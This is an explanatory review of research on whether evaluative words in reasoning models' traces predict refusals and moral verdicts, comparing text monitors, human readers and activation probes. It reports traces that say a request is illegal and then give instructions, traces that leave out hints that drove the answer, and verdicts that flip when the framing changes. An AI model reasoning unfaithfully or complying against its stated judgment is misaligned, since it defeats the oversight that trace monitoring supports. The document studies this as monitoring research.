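# Do Evaluative Words in a Model's Reasoning Trace Predict Its Final Verdict?

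## What it means for a word to predict a verdict

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. This often improves the answer, especially in mathematics, and people also read the working to find out what the model is about to do. When the model faces a moral question, or a request it should perhaps refuse, the working contains many evaluative words, which are words that rate or prescribe conduct, such as "should", "acceptable", "wrong" and "harmful". Readers naturally take these words as signs of the model's verdict, but how good they are as signs depends largely on what "sign" means.

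A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it processes the prompt and its own earlier output through successive layers, computing numbers called activations, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. A reasoning model first generates a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, and then an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents this output as a trace between two special tags, followed by the answer. When the model starts the answer, its input includes both the prompt and the trace. The trace can therefore shape the answer, but the model can also derive the answer from the prompt without using the trace.

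*TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, has 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer from four reasoning models, with a safety label on each part. A trace and its answer don't always get the same label. Some unsafe traces end in safe answers, even though the overall shares labeled unsafe are nearly equal, at 46% of traces and 45% of answers.

A verdict is the model's final decision, which may be a moral judgment, a refusal or an action. To study moral judgments, Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, and asked for rulings such as "permissible". When a user asks for something dangerous, the verdict is whether to refuse or comply. When a model works as an agent with tools, the verdict is whether to take an action, such as sending an email. A moral judgment is itself an evaluative word, so it can appear early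 in the trace and trivially "predict" the verdict. A refusal is a decision about helping, and a model can call a request harmful and still help. Evaluative words are linked even less directly to actions.

### Prediction, cause and report

When a trace contains "harmful" and ends in a refusal, someone who points to the word may be making any of three claims. The modest claim is that the word predicts refusal, meaning that traces with the word end in refusal more often than traces without it. A stronger claim is that the word helped cause the refusal, so the model would have been less likely to refuse if the word had been absent or replaced with its opposite. The third claim is that the word is an accurate report, describing something that was part of the computation behind the refusal. People easily confuse these claims, but each can be true without the others.

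A word can predict a verdict without causing it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models stories in which someone witnesses a crime, and asked for a yes or no followed by a reason. In one story, a best friend commits a burglary. When asked whether reporting it is right, OpenAI's o3-mini answered yes, and its reason relied on words related to fairness. When asked whether people do report it, the model answered no, and its reason used the words "loyalty" and "betraying". A reader who saw only the reasons could guess the answers, but the words in those reasons cannot have caused the answers because the model wrote the answers first.

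Text can help cause a verdict without reporting or predicting it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects several such cases from earlier work. In one, some models solve problems they otherwise fail when they write or read a meaningless row of dots before answering, presumably because the dots give the model more steps of computation. The dots report nothing, and because they look the same before any answer, they don't help predict which one will follow.

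A trace can also predict a model's answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying digits, which also leads to its answer of 95. But its internals showed that it had combined a rough lookup ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with other addition features.

A written step can report a model's computation without causing its answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace that works out the square root of 144. If the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted, the model still answers 12. The step may well describe one of the ways the model reaches 12, since a model can recall a memorised fact and calculate at the same time, but the answer doesn't depend on the written line. An accurate report can also fail to predict the verdict. If a model weighed possible harm on every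 request and truthfully wrote "this could be harmful" every time, the sentence wouldn't help anyone guess the verdict.

### Faithfulness, and whether a trace is an explanation

Researchers call a trustworthy trace "faithful", and they have used the word for all three claims. The usual definition concerns report. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the true reasoning process behind the model's prediction. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) calls this "explanatory" faithfulness and distinguishes it from "causal" faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the trace. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead defines faithfulness in terms of prediction, so an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.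 The usual sense is the most helpful, so here faithfulness means the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer.

Faithfulness differs from plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent, persuasive explanation can still miss the computations that mattered. Researchers cannot observe those computations directly in full, so they rely on proxies, which can disagree. *On Measuring Faithfulness* argues that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, because the tests look only at those outputs.

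Barez and colleagues make the best-known case against reading a trace as an explanation. They require that a trace's steps be sound, that the answer causally depend on those steps, and that the steps disclose all the relevant causes. Their check for dependence is to replace an assertion with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the assertion was irrelevant. For a refusal, one would change "this is harmful" to "this is harmless" and see whether the model still refuses. They argue that real traces often fall short of these requirements, based partly on experiments in which models follow a hint in the prompt and never mention it.

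They attribute this to the transformer, the network design behind these models, which computes along many routes in parallel. Text proceeds one step at a time, so a single narrative can cover only some of those routes. The routes are also redundant. If one is blocked, another may take over, which is why deleting a step often changes nothing. They conclude that a chain of thought is not in itself an explanation and that anyone who relies on one also needs a causal check. They would still keep traces because they think them useful for communication, and they acknowledge that the evidence about internal routes comes mostly from smaller models.

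In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that omits a hint is incomplete, as any short narrative of a distributed computation must be, but not therefore unfaithful. For some of the models they tested, other measures found that more than half of the traces the hint test had flagged as unfaithful were faithful. This objection has some force for evaluative words, because a trace can leave out a great deal and still correctly report that harm was a consideration. For these words, it matters more whether the verdict depends on them, which means that changing "harmful" to "harmless" would affect it.

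### Why the bare word is ambiguous

Even the modest claim of prediction has a problem, because a word on its own doesn't indicate a particular verdict. "Harmful" may describe the request ("this is a harmful thing to ask for"), an option the model later rejects ("refusing would be harmful to someone in pain"), or the conclusion ("so helping would be harmful"). "Should" fits equally well in "I should refuse" and "I should help". Negation reverses a word's meaning. Quoting a policy against harmful content doesn't establish whether the policy covers the case.

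In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied how reasoning models handle dangerous requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border. The traces often mix acknowledgements of harm with plans for an answer, and either can come before a refusal or before compliance. In their opening example, a model called s1.1 writes that the task is illegal and that it should not respond, but then gives instructions.

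*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had to account for this ambiguity in its rubric for traces in which DeepSeek-R1 was told to leave out ethical considerations. The rubric separates traces where an ethical concern is absent, where the model sets it aside, and where the model raises it as an objection before complying anyway. A trace that mentions ethics only to announce a purely practical answer counts as "set aside", though a word count would record it as moral reasoning.

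Models that read text have a related weakness, which matters because monitors are often models. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) tested whether models judge that a sentence expresses an obligation. On one set of sentences, GPT-4o answered yes 6% of the time when they contained no word like "must" or "should", 99% when they did, and 89% when the word was negated. The last figure is defensible, since "must not" also expresses a kind of duty. But it fits the general pattern that the word marks that a norm is under discussion, while the rest of the sentence determines whether the norm requires or forbids something.

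The absence of a cue word can also mislead. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026), which compares ways to spot changes of mind in traces, points out that "x is positive but less than 1" contains "but" and revises nothing, while a real revision may use no cue word at all. Madur searched 286 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the textbook vocabulary of ethical theories and found none in 261 of them. The model wrote instead about things like respecting a person's autonomy. Those traces were short summaries, which probably made the textbook terms less likely to appear. Writers also differ in vocabulary, so a threshold that suits one may not suit another. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) counted "must", "should", "have to" and similar expressions in general writing and found 9.7 per 10,000 words for Claude against 25.7 for people.

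### A worked example

In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 traces, of which 700 end in refusal and 300 in compliance. The word "harmful" appears in 90% of the traces that end in refusal and 70% of those that end in compliance.

| | "harmful" appears | "harmful" absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Compliances | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

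Before looking at a trace, a reader should put the chance of refusal at 70%. If the word appears, the chance rises to 75% (630 of 840 traces). The increase is only five percentage points, even though the word appears in 90% of refusals, because it also appears in 70% of compliances. The word's absence is more informative, since it lowers the chance of refusal to about 44% (70 of 160 traces), but it is also less common. Guessing "refusal" every time is right for 700 of the 1,000 traces, while predicting refusal only when the word appears is right for 720.

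Even that small gain may have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose that half the traces come from blatantly dangerous requests. The model refuses all 500 and writes "harmful" in 490. The other half come from borderline requests, of which it refuses 200, and "harmful" appears in 70% of the refusals (140) and 70% of the compliances (210). These figures add up to the totals in the table. Yet among the borderline requests, the only ones where the outcome was in doubt, the word is equally common in refusals and compliances, so it doesn't help predict the verdict. It tracks how alarming the request was, which a reader could already tell from the request itself.

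Holding the prompt fixed controls for its wording. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so one prompt can yield many traces and sometimes different verdicts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) selects prompts whose traces lead to different outcomes. If, for a single prompt, "harmful" appears more often in the traces that end in refusal than in those that end in compliance, the prompt's wording cannot explain the difference. The word might still follow from a decision the model had in effect already made, so this comparison can show that the word predicts the verdict beyond what the prompt predicts, but not whether it causes the verdict.

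### Probes and scores

Studies of traces often compare readers of the text with a linear probe, a small classifier that works from activations. Chan and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each sentence of a trace, compressed them to 50 numbers and fitted a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers (hence "linear") and converts it into a probability that the answer will be safe. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the verdict, but not that the model uses it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their result may be correlation.

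Chan and colleagues score predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, recall is the share of cases with the outcome that were flagged, and F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 depends heavily on which outcome is being flagged. In the invented example, a reader who takes the absence of "harmful" as a sign of compliance has a precision of 56%, a recall of 30% and an F1 of 0.39. When the same guesses are scored on finding refusals, F1 is 0.82, the same as for guessing "refusal" every time. An F1 figure therefore means little without the name of the outcome and a baseline. Chan and colleagues try to identify safe answers, in data where up to three quarters of the answers are unsafe.

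AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn refusal has a higher score than a randomly drawn compliance, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The word "harmful" in the example gets 0.60. For comparison, *CoRA* (2026) used surface features of the language in traces to predict whether answers were correct, and many of its values on medical and science questions lie between 0.50 and 0.60. Its values were higher on mathematics, where one model reached 0.741 after a training method designed to align its confidence with its reasoning.

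### What a direct test would need

A direct lexical test would fix a list of evaluative words in advance, count them in traces and measure how well the counts predict the verdict. For the result to mean much, it would need several things:

- Polarity. Each occurrence needs a code for what the word rates (the request, helping, refusing) and in which direction.
- Negation and quotation, so that "not harmful" and a recited policy do not count as condemnations.
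- A baseline that sees only the prompt. What the trace contributes is the gain over that baseline.
- Prompts that the predictor has not met in training. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that classifiers built on weighted word counts do well on some safety benchmarks when the same telltale keywords occur in the training and test data, and get much worse when the test withholds those keywords.
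- Comparison within a prompt, between traces that end differently.

It would also help to cut each trace off before the verdict appears, since "so I should refuse" predicts refusal trivially.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this, or even the crude version that regresses verdicts on a word list. The closest is a side experiment by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *RAPO*, a paper about training models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. They split the traces of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, into sentences and marked a sentence as safety reasoning if it contained any of about twenty strings, including "harm", "ethic", "cannot" and "should not". On undisguised harmful requests, these sentences made up 36.8% of the trace text when the model refused and 17.6% when it complied. The share was higher for refusals in all five sets of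 prompts.

That is evidence that safety talk goes with refusal, but how to interpret it is less clear. A search for "harm" also matches "harmless", and "cannot" may be the refusal itself. A model that goes on to plan a full answer adds sentences without keywords, which lowers the keyword share even if every warning stays in place. The amount of safety talk also depends heavily on the prompt. On a benchmark with three levels of disguise, safety sentences took up 24.8% of the text in refusals at the hardest level, less than the 27.2% in compliances at the easiest. A cut-off that worked on simple requests would misclassify difficult ones, where a monitor is most needed.

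## Predicting refusal and compliance from the text of the trace

Nobody seems to have tested whether evaluative words alone predict a model's verdict, but Chan and colleagues tested whether the text containing them does. They showed people, language models and trained classifiers a harmful request and the trace a model had written, and asked them to predict whether the model's answer would be safe. If words such as "illegal" and "should not" reliably signaled refusal, these predictors would do well. They did better than chance, but a linear probe on the model's activations was usually more accurate.

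### The prediction task

The traces came from five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three are from the s1.1 series and were fine-tuned on 1,000 science and mathematics samples from DeepSeek-R1. The other two, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, were fine-tuned on 800,000 such samples. All five started from models with safety training, but training on reasoning tends to weaken refusals, and none had further safety training afterwards. On StrongReject, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, only about 27% of s1.1-7B's answers were safe.

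Chan and colleagues also used 450 requests from SORRY-Bench and 200 from HarmBench. Each benchmark has an automated evaluator that labels answers safe or unsafe. "Safe" covers both refusals and answers without harmful instructions, so a small model that agrees to help but writes something useless may count as safe, which a reader could not tell from the evaluative words in its trace.

To get more data, the team cut each trace after every sentence and had the model answer from each shortened trace. With traces limited to 500 tokens, this produced 10,263 trace-answer pairs for s1.1-7B on the StrongReject requests. The team tested the monitors only on requests that were not in their training data.

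Some of the monitors were large language models (GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-nano and the reasoning model o4-mini), prompted with instructions and sometimes 100 labeled examples. Another was ModernBERT, a small language model that the team fine-tuned to classify traces. The team also ran the benchmarks' own evaluators on the trace in place of the answer, and predicted an unsafe answer whenever the evaluator classified the trace as unsafe. Seven graduate students in computer science also judged 60 test items, one group with access to 100 labeled examples and the other without.

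### How people and classifiers did

On StrongReject traces from s1.1-7B, the probe reached an F1 of 69.1 out of 100 for finding safe answers. GPT-4.1-nano reached 52.1 and ModernBERT 43.6. The baseline, which guesses "safe" at random as often as safe answers occur in the training data, scored 27.0. The probe also scored highest on SORRY-Bench (71.1) and HarmBench (73.7). ModernBERT did much better on HarmBench (65.0) than elsewhere. In a separate test, the probe beat the students and the GPT models after training on only 100 examples.

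The students without examples had an average F1 of 57, against 52 for those who could study the examples. With seven people and 60 items, that difference could easily be chance, but the examples didn't help much. The students who had them also agreed with each other less. One said they "simply could not learn any pattern", and another estimated that studying all 100 examples properly would take at least 12 hours.

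In interviews afterwards, students said they relied on surface cues such as the length of the trace, transition words and keywords like "illegal", but that these cues had no consistent relation to the answer. This is the closest the study comes to evidence about a single evaluative word, and it is only a few readers' impression. Nobody counted how often "illegal" appeared before each kind of answer.

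Such cues also fail to predict the answer in the study's opening example, where s1.1 writes two apparent signs of refusal but then gives instructions. Chan and colleagues write that apparently safe traces lead to unsafe answers "in many cases", and vice versa, but they give no count.

The token limit may account for some of these contradictions. As the limit rose from 500 to 4,000 tokens, the average trace grew almost in proportion, from 33 sentences to 239. This suggests that most traces hit the limit and the model had to answer before it finished reasoning. A trace that stops just after a warning might have continued with a reason to help. But the text classifiers did slightly worse on longer traces, while the probe stayed at about 70. If interrupted reasoning were the main problem, a higher limit should have improved the classifiers' predictions.

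### What the trace adds to the request

Every monitor received the request as well as the trace, and Chan and colleagues did not test one that received only the request. Their baseline uses neither, so beating it doesn't prove that the words of the trace helped.

Their early-prediction experiments show roughly how much the request matters. They applied the probe to growing portions of each trace to predict the answer that followed the complete trace. For two sets of 7B traces, one with a 500-token limit and one with a 4,000-token limit, F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. With none of the trace, the probe has only activations from the request, yet its score of about 50 is close to GPT-4.1-nano's score with the request and the whole trace. The two figures come from different runs, but it is possible that much of the text monitors' success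 came from the request.

The trace improved the probe's performance by another 25 to 30 points, so the activations gain information about the verdict as the model writes, at least in these models. The improvement was roughly linear in the larger s1.1 models but levelled off in the R1-Distill models.

The team then varied how far ahead the probe had to predict. From the first 30 to 40 sentences of a trace, probes trained for this task could predict the answer 50 sentences later with an F1 of 50 to 60. With five sentences or fewer, the F1 fell to between 35 and 40. Surprisingly, probes trained only to predict the immediate answer did better at long range than probes trained for it. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may largely settle on its answer early and spend the rest of the trace elaborating. A more cautious reading is that the answer a model would give partway through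 a trace is usually the one it will give later. That could be true even if the later text sometimes changes the answer. Only experiments that fix or resample the trace can establish whether it does.

### How large the probe's advantage is

The F1 scores make the text monitors look better against the baseline than they are. If 27% of answers are safe, a monitor that labels every answer safe has a precision of 27% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 43. ModernBERT's 43.6 is no real improvement on that. GPT-4.1-nano did better, at 52.1, but on s1.1-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B it did worse than labeling every answer safe.

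F1 also depends on the threshold a monitor uses to separate safe from unsafe. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, instead summarizes precision across all thresholds. A random ranking's score equals the percentage of answers that are safe, and a perfect ranking scores 100. The table compares PR-AUC scores on StrongReject. For the harmfulness classifiers (the benchmark evaluators applied to the trace), it shows the best of three variants, which differ in whether they judge the whole trace or its paragraphs.

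| Model | "Safe" every time, F1 | GPT-4.1-nano, F1 | Harmfulness classifier, F1 | Probe, F1 | Harmfulness classifier, PR-AUC | Probe, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 43 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B | 25 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 62 | 51.6 | 66.6 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 37 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41 | 37.7 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

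The probe has the best F1 for all five models, but it clearly leads in PR-AUC on only two. It ties with a text classifier on s1.1-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and loses to one on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For those three models, ranking by text was about as good as ranking by activations, or better. The probe probably kept its lead in F1 partly because it had learned its threshold from labeled examples, whereas the harmfulness classifiers used one meant for judging answers.

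So the text does carry a signal. Random ranking would score 27 on s1.1-7B, and the best harmfulness classifier scored 58.7. ModernBERT, whose yes-or-no guesses were poor, still scored 47.9. Without a comparison to a monitor that reads only the request, it's hard to know how much of this signal comes from the trace.

It is also unclear how much of the prediction depends on evaluative words. The harmfulness classifiers are meant to detect harmful content, such as steps for smuggling drugs, rather than disapproval. A classifier is likely to predict an unsafe answer if a model drafts the steps and then refuses. It may detect nothing harmful in the trace if the model writes "this is illegal and I should refuse" and then helps anyway. Its score therefore mostly reflects whether harmful drafting precedes harmful answers. Chan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1-nano relies on the same content, because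 its scores are similar, but two monitors can reach similar scores in different ways.

A probe applied to a reasoning trace may also respond partly to alarming language. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests. The probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where they flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes were tested on requests, not traces, so this evidence is only indirect.

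### Later studies

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues repeated the comparison on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the same three benchmarks. They sampled traces, cut them at various points, and had two language models and a probe predict whether the continuation would be safe. Most answers were safe this time, which makes F1 even less useful, since a monitor can score above 80 by always predicting "safe". They also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe answers and the accuracy on unsafe answers. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

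| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-nano | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% | 63.8% | 71.4% |
| StrongReject | 64.1% | 68.1% | 74.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The probe again outperforms the better text monitor, but only by four to eight points, and neither is close to reliable. The two studies also got different safety rates for the same model. About 23% of its StrongReject answers were labeled safe in Chan and colleagues' study, compared with about 69% in Anwar and colleagues'. Differences in trace length, sampling or scoring might explain the gap, which shows how much these results depend on the setup.

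Anwar and colleagues then trained the model to write more informative traces. For each request, they sampled several traces with their answers. A trace received a higher reward if its answer was more probable after it than after the other traces for that request. This rewards the model for including whatever distinguishes one outcome from another for the same request, without indicating which outcomes are safe. A further penalty discouraged the model from changing which answers follow a given trace, to make it harder to develop a private code.

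After this training, the balanced accuracy of the better text monitor rose to 74.6% on HarmBench, 73.4% on StrongReject and 69.8% on SORRY-Bench. These figures roughly match or exceed the probe's accuracy before training, though the probe improved as well. How well text predicts a verdict therefore depends partly on training and can change between versions of a model. The training also changed the model's decisions, reducing unsafe answers on HarmBench from 25.7% to 19.0%, so the monitors' improvement cannot be attributed to clearer wording alone.

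R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had no safety training after its reasoning training. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) came closer to testing models that did in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B complied with only about a quarter of a hard set of harmful requests. A probe on the activations at the first token of the trace predicted whether the model would refuse or comply, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. A classifier given only the first word performed near chance for three of the models and reached an AUROC of 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B. But the first word is a very weak test of whether the text predicts the outcome, because the model hasn't written any evaluation yet.

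Their analysis of whole traces is more relevant to evaluative language. Three language models labeled each sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of traces switched from one leaning to the other, so the conflicted traces that the students in the earlier study had difficulty with may be less common in the models tested in this one. When the team resampled answers before and after each switch, most switches did not significantly change the outcome.

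Ri and colleagues also gave the four models additional safety training by several methods. The early signal in the activations remained intact after training on the model's own traces, but training on traces from elsewhere weakened it, lowering AUROC by 0.11 on average. A probe's advantage may therefore depend on how developers trained the model to refuse. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have compared human readers, text monitors and a probe together on a model with this kind of safety training.

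### Counting words in other tasks

Researchers have more often tested simple features of wording on questions with a right answer. *CoRA* measured nine kinds of feature in each trace, including length, number of steps, variety of vocabulary, and the density of hedges ("maybe"), connectives ("therefore") and signs of backtracking ("wait"). It used a logistic regression on these features to predict whether the answer was correct. The regression did little better than guessing on medical and science questions, but on mathematics its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.82 for the three models before any extra training. Mathematical mistakes may leave more visible signs, such as repeated attempts, whereas a model can state a misremembered medical fact as smoothly as a true one.

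*Smart Picks in the Dark* includes a purer test of word counting. Its Regex-Count baseline counts expressions such as "wait", "but", "alternatively" and "let me check" in a model's solutions, and treats a high count as a sign that the model is unsure. The researchers used this count to decide which mathematics problems to label, which to train on without labels and which to discard. They compared it with a count of tokens that attract sustained attention from later parts of the trace. The model trained using the attention method averaged 49.5 on mathematics benchmarks, against 47.6 for Regex-Count and 46.4 for random selection. On other reasoning benchmarks, the scores were 64.9, 63.4 and 61.2, in the same order. The test is also indirect, because it measures how useful the selected problems were for training rather than how well the words predicted errors.

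Refusal ought to be easier to predict from wording than correctness is, because a model can write in its trace that it will refuse. Correctness depends on facts outside the model, and a model can't report an error it hasn't detected. In the keyword experiment in *RAPO*, safety language took up more of the trace in refusals, which is consistent with this. But safety training may also teach a model to write warnings habitually, which would make them uninformative. Hedges in a mathematics solution are less prone to this problem, since training there usually rewards the right answer rather than a particular tone.

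Fixed phrases can also miss refusals in finished responses, where the model's decision is visible. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared two ways of recognizing refusals against the researchers' hand labels for models' responses to 50 harmful instructions. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot help with that" never misclassified compliance as refusal, but it found only 36% of the refusals. A language model trained to judge safety found 84%. A phrase list is likely to miss many refusals in traces too, since a model may decide to refuse there without using any of the listed phrases.

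## Moral language and verdicts in ethical dilemmas

The verdict in an ethical dilemma is itself a moral judgment, so evaluative words should be more closely tied to it than to a refusal. Several studies have compared the moral language models write with the verdicts they reach. The text comes before the verdict in some studies and after it in others, which greatly affects how to interpret a match between them.

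Text that a model writes can influence its verdict only if it comes before the verdict. When the model explains a verdict it has already given, the verdict can influence the explanation, because it is in the model's context and the model usually writes something consistent with it. The evaluative words in such an explanation may match the verdict very well without revealing anything about how the model reached it.

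### Explanations written after the verdict

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* comes closest to providing a count of moral words. Models answered yes or no about reporting a crime and then gave a reason. The 1,296 prompts varied how serious the crime was and how close the witness was to the culprit, and asked whether reporting is right, whether people report, or whether the model itself would. The researchers counted words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which assigns words to values such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Each reason contained about five of these words. Reasons for reporting had larger shares of fairness and authority words, while reasons for staying silent had a larger share of loyalty words.

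Much of this pattern may come from the prompt. As the culprit changes from a stranger to a family member, models use more loyalty words and choose reporting less often. Knowing that the burglar is the witness's brother is enough to expect both changes. When asked what is right or what they would do, the models also chose reporting more than 90% of the time on average, which leaves little variation for the words to predict. When asked what people do, they predicted reporting about half the time. The dictionary also has weaknesses. *MFTCXplain* (2025) notes that people's use of loyalty and authority words does not track how much they care about those values, although their use of care, fairness and purity words does.

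A larger study shows how readily models use condemning words once their verdict changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, and then wrote a paragraph of explanation. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed no one. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models switched to blaming him. He was now described as "paternalistic" in one explanation and "judgmental and unsupportive" in another, although he had done the same thing in both versions.

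Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also scored how confident the explanations sounded. They counted confident words such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtracted hedges such as "seems" and "perhaps", and divided by the length of the text. They left out "should", "wrong" and "is justified" because those words express obligation or blame rather than certainty, so the score does not cover evaluative words. In deciding what to leave out, they reviewed 200 uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" and found no hedges. About two thirds endorsed something directly, as in "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest were remarks like "It's reasonable to feel upset". Such remarks are compatible with any verdict, since a person can be understandably upset and still behave badly.

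The differences in confidence were tiny. Retelling a post in the third person raised the score by 0.082 per 100 words, or one extra confident word (or one fewer hedge) in about 1,200 words, which is too small a change to notice in a single paragraph. The same retelling changed 27.3% of verdicts, more than any other rewrite of the posts, so the explanations became slightly more confident where the verdicts were least stable.

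### Asking for the reasons first

If a model's reasons help determine its verdict, asking for the reasons first should sometimes change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on 100 unaltered posts. They also tested keeping the verdict first but moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task. The table shows how often each change produced a different verdict. The last column gives the noise floor, the share of posts where three runs of the original prompt did not all give the same verdict.

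| Model | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 9.8% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 8.3% |

Writing the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, well above the noise floor of 8.3%. But moving the instructions changed almost as many without giving the models any new chance to reason, so much of the effect could be a general sensitivity to the format of the prompt. The noise floor is also probably too low for this comparison. It was measured on the full set, where more than half the verdicts blamed the other party and those verdicts were by far the most stable, whereas the 100 posts in this test were balanced across four verdicts.

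The order did slightly change how often the models put all the blame on one side. On the same 100 posts, they did so 67.2% of the time when they explained first and 71.0% when they gave the verdict first. Perhaps writing about both parties makes it harder to blame only one.

Whether models reason before or after deciding also affects which moral reasons appear. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 variations on the trolley problem and asked which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. The models either reasoned step by step before deciding or gave their reasons afterward. A language model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist (appealing to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved) and eight deontological (appealing to duties or principles, such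 as treating everyone equally). Its labels matched human labels fairly well (F1 of 0.82).

| | Reasons before the decision | Reasons after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consequentialist reasons minus share of deontological reasons | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| How often models saved the larger group (1 = always) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

On average, the reasons models give before deciding lean very slightly toward consequences, and their later explanations lean further that way. Samway and colleagues summarize this as reasoning that favors duty and later explanations that favor consequences, but the reasoning favors duty only by comparison. Most of these models were ordinary ones told to think step by step. Of six models trained to reason, five produced traces that were more consequentialist than the step-by-step reasoning of a similar ordinary model.

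The second row of the table is more surprising. Models talked more about duty when they reasoned first, yet they also saved the larger group more often. Anyone who took talk of duty as a sign that a model would not count lives would have predicted the opposite. One reason is that "Egalitarianism", the view that all lives have equal value, counts as deontological but gives a reason to save five people over one. The models that appealed to it more also tended to save more people. The two rows do not cover exactly the same cases, since the first includes dilemmas with groups of equal size, but the mismatch between duty talk and choices is a good reason not to infer a choice from the moral theory a text resembles.

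### Re-checking as a sign of a hard case

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also studied reasoning traces, which come before the verdict even when the prompt asks for the verdict first, because that instruction applies only to the final answer. They collected 9,831 traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Each model judged a larger sample of 1,200 original and altered posts in three formats: verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system prompt. Another model then marked whether each trace contained re-checking, such as the question "Wait, am I being too harsh?" or the best case for the person blamed in the verdict.

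When the traces showed re-checking in all three formats, the verdicts agreed across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when none did. Different models also agreed with each other much less on the posts that prompted the most re-checking (24.6% against 81.7%).

The most likely explanation is that close cases cause both the re-checking and the unstable verdicts. The re-checking does not predict which way the verdict will go. After writing "am I being too harsh?", a model may soften its verdict or justify the harshness. A reader who sees that question should be less confident in the verdict they expected, but has no reason to expect the opposite one.

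The study gives two inconsistent rates for re-checking: 45.8% of traces in the main text and 85.6% in an appendix. The discrepancy affects the evidence that re-checking depends on the post rather than on the habits of a particular model. When one model re-checked on a post, the others did so 85.2% of the time. That would be strong evidence if the overall rate were 45.8%, but it is about what chance would produce if the rate were 85.6%. The higher rate would also mean that very few posts had no re-checking, which would make the figure of 76.2% less reliable.

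Re-checking also varies in quality. According to the appendix, half of Claude's traces contained re-checking substantial enough that it might have changed the verdict, compared with 14% of QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B often wrote "but wait" and went through the alternatives again, and its verdicts were the least stable of the reasoning models tested. The phrase "but wait" alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is reconsidering its verdict.

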